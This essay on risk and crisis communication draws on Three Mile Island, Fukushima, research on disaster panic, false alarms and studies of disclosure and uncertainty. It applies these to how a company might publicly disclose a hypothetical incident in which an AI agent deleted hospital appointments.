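Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. A staff group that included Sandman, the Public's Right to Information Task Force, examined what people had been able to learn. The commission concluded that the public's right to information had not been well served. It found serious problems with the sources, with how they passed information to the press and with how journalists reported it, but no systematic cover-up.

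Much of the trouble began with people who didn't know the facts. Neither the company nor the NRC had a specific plan for informing the public about an accident, and confused officials tended to settle on the most hopeful reading of what they knew. Communication between engineers and reporters caused more errors. Transcripts show that the engineers were easier to follow on the telephone to each other, when they said things like "a load of core damage", than at news conferences, where they made the same point in language that no reporter understood. Few of the reporters knew enough about reactors to ask what the engineers meant.

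Not everyone accepted the finding on a cover-up. The usual source for the opposing case is *Reporting Of Information Concerning The Accident At Three Mile Island* (Meyers, 1981), written for a committee of the House of Representatives. The campaigners who republish it say the NRC and the industry colluded. The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a cover-up. Herbein could have kept silent about the gas release without any plan, by answering only what he was asked, but residents were no better informed than if he had meant to deceive them.

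The investigators also expected to find sensational reporting but mostly didn't. They analysed the first week's coverage by television networks, wire services and major newspapers. Of the passages that were clearly alarming or clearly reassuring, 60% were reassuring. The figure was 73% when they counted only passages on technical matters, leaving out frightened residents and complaints about poor information.

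The count of reassuring passages shows that the coverage was not mostly alarming, but it doesn't measure accuracy. On Wednesday and Thursday, the reassuring statements about the reactor were often wrong. Sandman, who had seen the reporters at work, thinks they were too ready to calm people and too slow to notice that their sources were ignorant and afraid. He also gives two reasons why people found such coverage frightening. One is that there was an enormous amount of it, and the sociologist Allan Mazur found that fear of a new technology follows the amount of coverage more than its content. The other is that local people could see that the officials insisting all was well were badly worried.

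### Why a small release had large effects

The accident at Three Mile Island killed no one, and the average radiation dose to people nearby was about that of a chest X-ray. The presidential commission that investigated the accident judged that its most serious health effect was severe mental stress. Yet tens of thousands of people marched against nuclear power in Washington in May 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new plants for most of a year, and the site's name became shorthand for nuclear danger.

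The psychologist Paul Slovic explained this gap with the idea of signal value, most influentially in a 1987 article in *Science*. An accident's signal value is how much people think they can learn from it about the chance of similar or worse accidents. A train crash that kills many people may barely change how dangerous people think trains are, because they already know roughly how often trains crash. But a small failure in an unfamiliar, dreaded technology can have immense consequences if people take it as a first warning. When Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate accidents by signal value, the ratings were highest for hazards that people considered poorly understood and potentially catastrophic, and the number of deaths and injuries did not predict the ratings well.

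In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others built this into a broader account, the social amplification of risk. In their account, few people experience a hazard directly. Most learn of it through scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends, who each select some details, emphasize or downplay them, and add an interpretation. People then respond by moving away, protesting, selling shares or voting, and their actions affect even companies that had no part in the accident, for example by leading to new regulation. The same process can also cause a deadly but familiar hazard to get too little attention.

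At Three Mile Island, the company minimised the gas release, the state government contradicted the company, and the press reported both accounts. By the end, residents were responding to the contradiction as much as to the gas. Critics have objected that the framework's term "amplification" implies that experts set a correct level of concern, which the public then distorts. In this case, the experts' own estimate was wrong for days. The framework also describes past events more readily than it predicts future ones, because a researcher can nearly always find, after the fact, some step that amplified a risk.

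A strong reaction to a small release could also be rational. The dose was low, but people had learned that trained operators could misread a reactor for hours and that a regulator could get its chemistry wrong. When engineers fed the accident's conditions into the manufacturer's simulator, it produced a total meltdown. Sandman compares the outcome to a drunk crossing a highway blindfolded and reaching the other side. By that analogy, people had good reason to worry about the next accident.

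### How much did the film matter?

Denton took an evening off during the crisis to see the film in Harrisburg, and a few hundred reporters went with him. But Sandman treats it as the latest of many such stories, because nuclear disasters had been a staple of science fiction since the early 1950s and almost everyone near the plant had already seen reactors go out of control in films, novels and comics. He thinks these stories made it easy to believe that a meltdown was about to happen. If the film pushed journalists towards alarm, it didn't show in their technical reporting, almost three-quarters of which was reassuring.

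Polls can't isolate the film's effect. In July 1977, 69% of Americans told CBS News and the *New York Times* that they approved of building more nuclear plants. In April 1979, only 46% did. The first poll came 20 months before the film, and the second came after both the film and the accident. Approval fell again, to 34%, in 1986 after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in the Soviet Union. There was no new film of comparable fame that time, so a real accident was evidently enough to move opinion.

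Opposition to nuclear power had also been growing before the film came out. California restricted new nuclear plants in 1976, and the following year police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at a building site in Seabrook, New Hampshire. According to Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media*, the film benefited from existing distrust, then gave people vivid images for understanding the accident. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation rather than a measured effect.

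The film had even less to do with the industry's economic decline. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and eventually cancelled every one ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had slowed after the oil crisis, while interest rates and construction costs had risen. The accident made this worse because new safety rules delayed plants already half built. Still, about 50 of those plants opened, and America's nuclear output roughly doubled in the decade after the accident. Sandman's phrase "devastating repercussions" is accurate if he means the damage to the industry's reputation and its prospects for new orders.

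The film may have mattered most because its plot turns on a utility that hides what it knows. Someone who had seen it came to the accident with a suspicion of the company as well as a picture of a meltdown. Metropolitan Edison then announced that the plant was cooling according to design and did not mention the gas release. If the company had been candid, the film might have seemed unfair. This account is an inference, since no one recorded how viewers and non-viewers interpreted the same statement, but it fits Mulkay's argument that people use fiction to fill in a story they have only partly heard.

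### How an AI incident differs

Because a reactor stays in one place, Thornburgh could advise people within a set distance of Three Mile Island, and everyone else could tell they were outside that area. An AI agent can act on computers in several countries at once, and the same model may be running for millions of other customers, who will want to know whether their copy could do the same thing.

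State inspectors took their own radiation readings off the site, and health officials tested the milk, so people didn't have to rely on Metropolitan Edison's word. No instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI incident. The best evidence is usually the developer's records of what the agent did, supplemented by any traces it left on other people's machines. Those records can be better than anything the operators had in 1979, when nobody could look inside the core. If a developer has kept them, it can reconstruct the agent's actions command by command, but outsiders can check the reconstruction only if the developer gives them access.

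The NRC could already shut the plant down. It had engineers who understood reactors, and it could send a senior official, Harold Denton, to the site within two days. It still misjudged the bubble and failed to correct itself in public, so having a regulator doesn't guarantee good information. But it gave residents someone to believe once they had stopped believing the company. After an AI incident, it may be unclear which authority should send an official like Denton, or whether any authority employs one.

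## Do frank warnings cause panic?

Officials and companies often hold back bad news because they expect people to panic. Clarke's *Panic* (2002) says the utility at Three Mile Island was trying to "ease the level of panic and concern" when it failed to tell people how serious the accident was. Films encourage the same expectation. In the 1950 thriller *Panic in the Streets*, experts race to contain a deadly disease in New Orleans without telling the city or the press, and Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argues that every disaster film since has repeated the plot. Fiction may therefore influence the people who write an announcement as well as the people who read it.

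### What disaster researchers mean by panic

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) found that scholars mostly use "panic" to mean either extreme and groundless fear or flight in which people drop even their strongest social obligations, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. Fear is common in disasters and usually reasonable. Whether officials should withhold a warning depends more on how often people flee blindly or trample each other than on how often they are afraid.

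The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, which has studied floods, earthquakes, chemical spills and other emergencies since 1963. *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) draws on more than 535 of the center's field studies. Survivors seldom fled wildly or broke down. They looked for their relatives, dug out their neighbours and often headed towards the damage to help. When they received a credible warning, they generally responded sensibly. Most of the serious problems arose in the organisations trying to help them. Quarantelli later told Clarke that after nearly 700 field studies he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic.

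People do flee in panic, but only under an unusual combination of circumstances. They must face a sudden threat to their lives in a confined space, believe they can still get out, and see that nobody around them can help. Quarantelli notes that people trapped in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine don't panic, because they see no way out.

Even a fire in a crowded room may not cause panic. In 1977, a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. When the staff told about 1,200 people in the cabaret room to leave, most filed calmly towards the exits. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and flames came in, but Clarke concludes that panic probably caused none of the deaths and that more people would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner. Mawson's *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* (2005) likewise describes groups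 who risked their lives by waiting too long to flee.

Much of this research relies on survivors' own accounts, and people may remember themselves as calmer than they were. It also defines panic narrowly, so fewer events count as panic, and Quarantelli explicitly left out financial panics. Depositors in a bank run aren't hysterical or trampling anyone, but thousands of them withdrawing their money can ruin the bank. A company may have good reason to fear that customers will leave after an incident, but it shouldn't call their leaving panic.

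Officials' fear of panic can itself do damage. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, the mayor of New Orleans ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters. The order came amid reports of mass violence, many of which turned out to be false or exaggerated. Clarke and Chess (2008) argue in *Elites and Panic* that elites may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, drawing partly on their research into the American anthrax attacks of 2001. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", which is fair, since a collection of examples can't show how often officials panic compared with everyone else.

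### The Martian invasion of 1938

The best-known evidence that fiction can cause mass panic is the reaction to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*. On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast the play as a concert interrupted by news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The psychologist Hadley Cantril published a study of the reaction, *The Invasion from Mars*, in 1940. According to Time's *Radio*, his team estimated that 6 million people heard the programme, 1.7 million believed it was news and 1.2 million were frightened.

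His interviews cannot support those totals. Potter (2003), in *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"*, explains that the team interviewed 135 people in detail and already knew that 100 of them had been upset. This was a good way to learn why people were afraid, but not how many were. The national estimates came from other surveys, and Campbell (2010) notes that Cantril counted people who were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited" together, so someone who found the play thrilling could have been counted with someone who ran out of the house.

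The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that there was almost no panic. They rely partly on the C.E. Hooper ratings service, which telephoned 5,000 households that night. WNYC's *75 Years Ago, 'War Of The Worlds' Started A Panic* quotes them as saying that only 2% were listening to Welles, and that none of those listeners called it a news broadcast. If 2% of 130 million Americans were listening, the audience was about 2.6 million, less than half of Cantril's estimate. But the size of the audience isn't known precisely. Hooper could reach only people who had a telephone and answered it, and Potter estimates that 9 to 12 million people were listening.

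Surviving letters about the broadcast are better evidence of what listeners did. A. Brad Schwartz read 1,974 of them, and according to Reason's *Fake News and False Memories*, six of the letter writers had fled their homes and another thirteen had been ready to. Pooley and Socolow go further in the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'* (2018), saying that fewer than 50 Americans fled outside. They state that number too confidently, because most people who fled probably didn't write to a broadcaster about it. Still, the letters make it hard to believe that crowds of thousands fled.

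Many people were afraid. The *New York Times* switchboard took 875 calls, and the city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, complained that the broadcast had crippled his police department's communications for about three hours. But most of the frightened people in these accounts were trying to find out whether the story was true, by calling the police, trying another station or looking out of the window. This is much as Quarantelli would expect, although enough people calling at once could block a telephone line that someone needed for a real emergency.

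Most of the stories of mass flight came from newspapers. Something similar happened in Sweden in 1973, when a radio station broadcast a fictional news report of an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Quarantelli reports that when researchers surveyed the audience, they found that fewer than 10% had believed the broadcast at all, fewer than 1% had done anything in response and nobody had fled. Communicators who worry about panic should therefore be skeptical of news reports that it has begun.

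### Fukushima: the forecast that residents didn't see

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. That afternoon the government's computer system, SPEEDI, began producing hourly forecasts of where the wind would carry radioactive material. Instruments at the plant had failed, so SPEEDI's operators had to assume a standard amount of radiation instead of entering the actual amount released. The maps could therefore show the likely direction of the plume but not how dangerous it was.

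The forecasts mattered most on 15 March. At 2.32 a.m. officials near the plant received a map showing the plume going south until late morning and northwest in the evening. Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* shows that this forecast almost matched later measurements. The science ministry used it to send a monitoring team to the northwest. The mayor of Namie, a town near the plant, didn't have the forecast when he decided that day to move residents to the city of Nihonmatsu. *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*, an account of the government inquiry's interim report, says that they travelled northwest, in the same direction as the radioactive material.

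Also on 15 March, the science minister and his senior officials decided to withhold the forecasts. An internal document said they "could by no means be released to the public", according to The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012). The government published the data on 23 March. Bellona (2011) reports that Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, explained to reporters that the forecasts had been incomplete and inaccurate. The forecasts were incomplete, but officials could have published the expected direction of the fallout and said plainly that they didn't know the dose.

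The inquiries disagreed about how much this would have helped. A private commission that reported in February 2012 and the cabinet's investigation, which finished that July, concluded that the government should have used SPEEDI in planning the evacuation. The parliamentary inquiry, also published in July 2012, found the forecasts of limited use for such decisions and recommended better radiation monitoring instead. Chino's comparison supports the first view. The forecasts were usually right about direction, allowing for an error of a few hours, but they failed when there was almost no wind. Chino works for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor developed SPEEDI, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he checked the forecasts against measurements published by Fukushima Prefecture.

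### Fukushima: the word "meltdown"

Until 14 March, a vice president of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the plant's owner, spoke publicly of a "possibility of meltdown". The company's president, Masataka Shimizu, then told him not to use the word. The Associated Press reported that TEPCO called the reactors' condition "core damage" for the next two months, although it knew the damage was much worse than the phrase implied. TEPCO's own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the fuel, according to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of 'meltdown'*. TEPCO began using the word in May, after a simulation showed that almost all the fuel in one reactor had melted.

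Three lawyers hired by TEPCO reviewed the episode and reported on 16 June 2016. According to The Japan Times (2016), they confirmed Shimizu's instruction, found that the delay broke no law and thought it highly likely that the government had pressured him. They had no direct evidence of pressure. The next day Yukio Edano, who had been the government's chief spokesman, denied pressuring the company, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former Japanese official denies pressuring power company*. On 21 June TEPCO's new president, Naomi Hirose, told reporters, "I would say it was a coverup". The apology that TEPCO (2016) published the same day did not include that phrase.

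TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, which gave people a reason to doubt the company for at least five years. The case also shows the value of defining an alarming term in advance. TEPCO already had a 5% threshold for a meltdown, so it could have explained what the word did and didn't mean instead of leaving people to take its meaning from *The China Syndrome*.

Edano said seven times that radiation would have "no immediate" effect on health, mostly when talking about food and drink. Sekiya (2026), in *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, considers this a fair description at the time, because acute radiation sickness was unlikely and the effects of longer exposure were unknown. But people came to hear it as a hint that they would fall ill later, and Sekiya thinks it probably prolonged their anxiety. Edano also needed to explain what he didn't know about the longer term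 and how people would find out.

### When a warning does harm

Fukushima also provides some of the best evidence against excessive caution. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan) attributes 60 deaths among hospital patients and nursing home residents in March 2011 to complications of the evacuation. Some spent hours on buses without proper medical care. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied 328 residents of five nursing homes and found that their death rate after the evacuation was about 2.7 times the rate before it. Fukushima Prefecture has since recognised more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster, though these include deaths from hardship after the earthquake and tsunami.

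These people died because others moved them badly, or moved them when they could have sheltered where they were. Candid information didn't kill them, and better information might have saved some. But their deaths show that an extra precaution can do harm.

Precautions can also be hard to withdraw. In 2012 the government adopted strict limits on radioactivity in food, partly to calm people. Hosono later told Sekiya that the government should have restored the normal limits once conditions returned to normal, but that the public would then have accused it of deception. Consumers kept avoiding Fukushima produce even after inspectors had tested every bag of the prefecture's rice. Sekiya concludes that a government introducing an emergency standard should set the conditions for ending it at the same time.

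Two medical cases show more directly how alarming information can hurt people who never panic. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Greek doctors and newspapers gave pregnant women conflicting and often frightening advice, although the radiation dose in Greece was low. Dimitrios Trichopoulos and colleagues (1987) estimated that women ended about 2,500 pregnancies they had otherwise wanted. Most of that harm came from bad information, but a 1995 warning in Britain was accurate. The government's drug safety committee announced that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer explains that the risk had gone from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills do. England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following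 year.

The pill scare is a better argument for caution than any story of stampeding crowds, because an official told the truth promptly and people still came to harm. That doesn't mean the committee should have kept quiet, since "one more woman in 7,000" would have been just as frank as "double" and much less frightening.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

At 8.07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency told everyone in the state by mobile phone that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The agency had no cancellation message ready and took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

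Few warnings could be more frightening than the false missile alert sent to people in Hawaii in January 2018. Some people ran or drove too fast. A widely shared video showed a man lowering children into a storm drain, which looks desperate but was a reasonable way to seek shelter. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed Twitter posts from that morning. During the alert, people mostly tried to understand, verify and share it, and many expressed fear. Afterwards they were angry, distrusted the authorities and complained that they hadn't known what to do. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver (2020) also analysed Twitter posts and found that anxiety took nearly two days to settle among people who had previously expressed little of it. Twitter users don't represent everyone in Hawaii, but their posts show plenty of distress and little sign of social collapse.

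About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado, so they offer evidence on whether repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond, which a single false alarm can't. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher share of false alarms. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action.

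JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) found no such pattern in surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took shelter, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Both survey teams found that people had little idea of their own county's rate, so it is puzzling that the rate would affect them. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but didn't observe people's decisions, so another difference between the areas could explain part of their result. The effect may well be real, but it is too uncertain to justify withholding a warning that is probably true.

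An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) suggests that including a probability in a warning can reduce the harm done when the warning turns out to be wrong. Participants decided repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads based on a forecast. Fewer false alarms made them only slightly more likely to follow the advice, but they made better decisions when they also saw the probability of frost. A forecast of a 30% chance of frost also isn't misleading if the night stays mild.

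### Warnings that leave people with nothing to do

A typical AI incident has none of the conditions that Quarantelli lists for panicked flight. Someone who reads on her phone that an AI agent broke into a company's servers isn't in a confined space with a threat, and fleeing would serve no purpose. There could be exceptions, for instance if an agent disabled a city's emergency services, but fear of panic is generally a poor reason to withhold news of an AI incident. The more likely harms resemble the pill scare and the long anxiety after Fukushima. A hospital might switch off a useful diagnostic program because an unrelated model misbehaved elsewhere, or people might worry for months about something they cannot influence.

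Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that people who receive a frightening message first judge how serious the threat is and then whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger; otherwise they try to control their fear by denying the threat or avoiding the subject. Witte and Mike Allen (2000) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people reacted most defensively to messages that caused strong fear but gave them little sense that action would help.

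Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined results from more than 27,000 participants and reached a milder conclusion. Frightening messages worked better when they told people they could protect themselves, but messages that left this out didn't backfire. Neither review settles the question for AI. Most of the experiments concerned smoking, cancer screening and similar subjects, where people can take a useful action even if the message doesn't mention it, whereas after many AI incidents an ordinary reader has no useful action to take.

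The United States tried something close to this between 2002 and 2011, when it announced the risk of terrorism as one of five colours. Officials repeatedly raised the level to orange, meaning "high", and usually told the public little more than to be vigilant. The colours were widely mocked, and the government replaced them with written alerts that describe the threat, recommend steps where there are any, and have an expiry date. An AI company could give its disclosure an expiry date even when it has no steps to recommend. It could tell readers that they don't need to do anything, explain why, and name the day on which it will confirm or correct this, so that they at least know when to expect an answer.

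## Is it better to disclose before the facts are complete?

Suppose a software company sells hospitals an AI agent that manages their appointments. On Monday morning, receptionists find that thousands of bookings have disappeared. The company can see that its agent deleted them, but its engineers will need about two weeks to find out why and to count them. A statement on Monday may contain errors, but if the company waits, patients will travel to appointments that no longer exist, and once a reporter works out the reason, the company will look as if it was hiding the problem.

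TEPCO held back too long after Fukushima. Metropolitan Edison's error at Three Mile Island was its overconfidence, not its speed, since it could have said just as quickly that it didn't yet know.

Companies often get conflicting advice about disclosing before the facts are complete. According to *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that disclose their own violations, crisis specialists urge quick and full disclosure, while lawyers worry about the consequences of a spokesperson's words. But some crisis specialists have said in interviews that they avoid giving details early because they might have to change them later.

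### Breaking one's own bad news

"Stealing thunder" means disclosing one's own bad news before anyone else does. The idea comes from research on trials, where psychologists asked whether jurors would think better of a defendant whose own lawyer was the first to mention something damaging about him. Crisis researchers then tested it with companies and public figures.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of experiments here. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician called Brian Wallace, who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. Some students learned this from an oversight committee and others from Wallace himself. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 when the committee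 revealed the donation and 4.75, still just below the middle of the scale, when he did. His credibility was also rated higher when he confessed (4.90, compared with 4.34), but that difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then pooled this experiment with five similar ones, some about a doctor who had neglected a patient, for a total of 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. Not every experiment had found the effect on its own. In the pooled data, stealing thunder improved ratings of trustworthiness (a correlation of 0.13), credibility (0.09) and expertise (0.08). These effects are small, and even the largest accounts for less than 2% of the variation in students' ratings of the speaker. Pooling all six experiments guards against reporting only the successes, but it isn't a meta-analysis of the field, because one team ran all of them with much the same materials.

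Earlier research had found that confessions work better when they give specific details of the offence, which a company may not have on the first day. For an unfinished investigation, the most useful finding from Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues is that Brian's trustworthiness rose by nearly another point in the main experiment, to about 5.7, when he explained either why he was coming forward or how his team had found the donation. Neither explanation added any substantial facts about the offence, and giving both worked no better than giving one. The software company could do the same on Monday by saying that a receptionist in Leeds noticed the missing bookings at 7.40 and that the company is speaking now so that patients can check before they travel. If the truth is less flattering, such as that a hospital complained on Friday and nobody read the email, the explanation probably won't help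 the company's reputation, but patients will have more need of it.

*Steal Thunder or Be Trumped Up* (Alriyami, 2020) tested the idea outside the classroom with 940 American Twitter users. They read tweets about invented crises at Dow, Cadillac, Nestlé and Southwest Airlines, sent either by the company or by the *New York Times*. When the company sent the tweet, people were more satisfied with the company, found it more credible and were more willing to buy from it. But this experiment, like those on Brian, changed who spoke as well as who spoke first. Outside experiments, people usually hear from both the company and the press, because newspapers report what a company has admitted and add what it left out.

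Confessing also works less well when it looks like a tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder worked as long as participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. Korean consumers in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) were cynical about companies that confessed, and the study concluded that a confession needs good follow-up action to work. The students who rated Brian gave much the same scores whether or not he had put things right, but they read a single short text and had no later conduct to judge. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the strategy may not work equally well everywhere.

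People also give a speaker more credit for confessing if nobody else was likely to find out. An AI company is seldom in that position when its agent has damaged another organisation, because the other organisation already knows. The company should still disclose promptly, but it shouldn't expect much credit for doing so.

A more basic reason for caution is that researchers recommend stealing thunder partly because it can make a crisis seem less severe. One explanation is that people value information less when someone volunteers it than when a reporter has to dig it up. This effect helps the company, but if the crisis is severe, it falsely reassures people. The experiments on Brian measured what people thought of him, not whether they understood what he had done. The better argument for speaking on Monday is that a patient who hears about the deletion that day can ring the hospital before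 Tuesday's appointment.

### How people decide who is to blame

The best-known theory of what to say next is situational crisis communication theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Coombs set out in its standard form in 2007. Its central claim is that a crisis damages an organisation's reputation to the extent that people hold it responsible, so the organisation should base its response on how much blame it expects.

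Coombs says an organisation should first tell people how to protect themselves, what has happened and what it is doing about it. It should consider its reputation only after that, by placing the crisis in one of three groups, which Schneider, Boman and Akin (2021) call clusters of responsibility. People assign the organisation little blame for a victim crisis, such as an earthquake, a false rumour or sabotage by an outsider. They assign it some blame for an accidental crisis, such as a technical failure it could not easily have foreseen, and a lot for a preventable crisis, where an employee made an avoidable mistake or managers knowingly took a risk. A history of similar crises or a bad reputation increases the blame, so an organisation with either should treat an accident as if it had been preventable.

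The advice depends on the type of crisis. After a victim crisis, the basic information may be enough, and the organisation can deny any false rumours. After an accident, it can offer an excuse, such as not having intended the harm and not being able to control the cause, or point out that the damage was limited. After a preventable crisis, it should accept responsibility, apologise and offer compensation.

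The company could truthfully describe the deleted appointments as either a technical failure or a human one, and under the theory each calls for a different response. If it says, "The model deleted the bookings because it misread an instruction," the failure is technical and the crisis counts as an accident, so the company could explain that it intended no harm and is restoring the data from backups. If it says, "We gave the model permission to delete live bookings and had nobody checking what it did," the failure is human and the crisis counts as preventable, so the company should apologise and pay the hospitals' costs.

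Both sentences describe the same deletion, and a company that cares mainly about its reputation will prefer the first. That choice is risky even for its reputation, because if a hospital later publishes the agent's permissions, people will move the crisis into the preventable group themselves and know that the company steered them away from it. The theory covers how people assign blame, not whether they are right, so the company can't use it to decide which sentence is fairer. That depends on what the company could reasonably have done. If it could easily have withheld permission to delete live bookings, omitting that fact would mislead people even if every word about the model was true.

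Applying the theory also means classifying the incident, which may not be possible yet. On Monday, the company doesn't know whether anyone reviewed the permissions, so it can't know whether the deletion was accidental or preventable. It can still follow all of Coombs's opening advice and address fault after it has investigated.

Researchers have tested whether blame damages a company's reputation and whether matching the response to the blame protects it. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies of both claims. *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, a response in the same issue, accepts that the theory has boundaries and that other approaches sometimes give better guidance. The first claim is close to common sense. A company in trouble would care more about the second, but an experiment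 on AI failures gives some reason to doubt that the exact match matters much.

### Blame and apology when an AI fails

In that experiment, a researcher named Choi had people read about an AI crisis at an invented company, which then denied responsibility, made an excuse or apologised. According to PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*, denial worked worst, and the difference between an excuse and an apology was not significant. Choi takes this to mean that acknowledging the problem matters most. That may be right, but a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equally good, and the company was invented, so participants had suffered no harm that called for an apology. Like Coombs, Choi allows that denial may suit a company facing a false accusation.

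De Freitas (2025) reports in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, a summary of his research for *Harvard Business Review*, that people tend to blame the AI first when an AI system fails. That does not necessarily protect the company, because he also found that people lose trust in other AI systems after one fails. They judge an AI more harshly if its makers have given it human traits, and they blame a company more if it overstated what its AI could do. A company that advertised its agent as a tireless colleague who never makes mistakes would therefore have trouble later presenting it as a faulty tool.

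When a person and an AI make a mistake together, people may also shift blame to the person because they think the AI had no real freedom to choose. In the appointments case, that person could be a receptionist who clicked "approve" on a list too long to read. If a statement mentions "human error" without saying whose, her colleagues and patients may blame her for a decision that the company's managers made.

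The company has to make the apology itself, even though chatbots apologise all the time. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users receive chatbot apologies, draws on the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve typical features of a full apology. For example, the speaker confirms a detailed factual record of what happened, accepts responsibility for the wrong and has the standing to apologise for it. A chatbot can produce the right words, but it didn't decide what permissions it would have, and it can't compensate a hospital.

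Because Smith requires a factual record, the company also can't apologise fully on Monday, when it doesn't yet know what it is apologising for. It can say that it is sorry patients have lost their appointments and that it will pay for rebooking them. Two weeks later, it can apologise for giving the agent too much access, if that was the cause. If it tries to do both on Monday, it will either apologise for something that didn't happen or use words so general that they could apply to any incident.

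### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Many officials and scientists believe that people lose confidence in anyone who admits uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments with 4,249 people. In one, everyone read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

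The range reduced trust only slightly, and the vague sentence reduced it more. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who had produced the number barely changed when they gave a range, but fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation when they used the vague sentence. People responded in the same way when the number concerned immigration, on which Britons disagree strongly, regardless of their own views about it.

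The team then ran a version of the experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about it. Readers who saw that unemployment was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. As in the earlier experiments, adding only the word "estimated" made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. Most people will read "an estimated 4,000 appointments" as "4,000", though the company that wrote it may think it has warned them the number could change.

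*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but had no effect on trust in its source. Older research was less encouraging. In several studies covered by a 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

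These results support saying "between 3,100 and 4,400 appointments" on Monday instead of waiting for an exact count. They are less relevant to explaining why the incident happened, which is what people most want to know. A cause has no numerical range, so a company has to describe its uncertainty in words, and verbal uncertainty lowered trust in the experiments. But the verbal statement tested was unusually empty, with no reason for the uncertainty and no date when it would end. A statement that gives both might do better, such as "We don't yet know why, because we are still recovering the agent's records from Sunday night, and we will report on Thursday," but these experiments didn't test one.

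The statisticians were also more trusted than an AI company is likely to be. BBC readers rated their trustworthiness at about 5.3 out of 7, whereas most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People also don't suspect statisticians of causing unemployment, but when a company says that it doesn't know why its own product failed, some will suspect that it does.

### First explanations outlast their corrections

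Guessing at the cause of an incident is risky because a wrong first explanation often keeps influencing people after someone corrects it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that someone had carelessly stored flammable liquids in a closet, and later that this was wrong. They remember the correction, but when researchers ask what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the liquids.

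As *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given* correction explains, corrections usually make people rely less on the false cause, but they often still rely on it more than people who never heard it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* cites an experiment in which researchers warned people in advance that false information tends to persist, and it still influenced them. This suggests that labeling a guess "preliminary" won't make it safe to publish.

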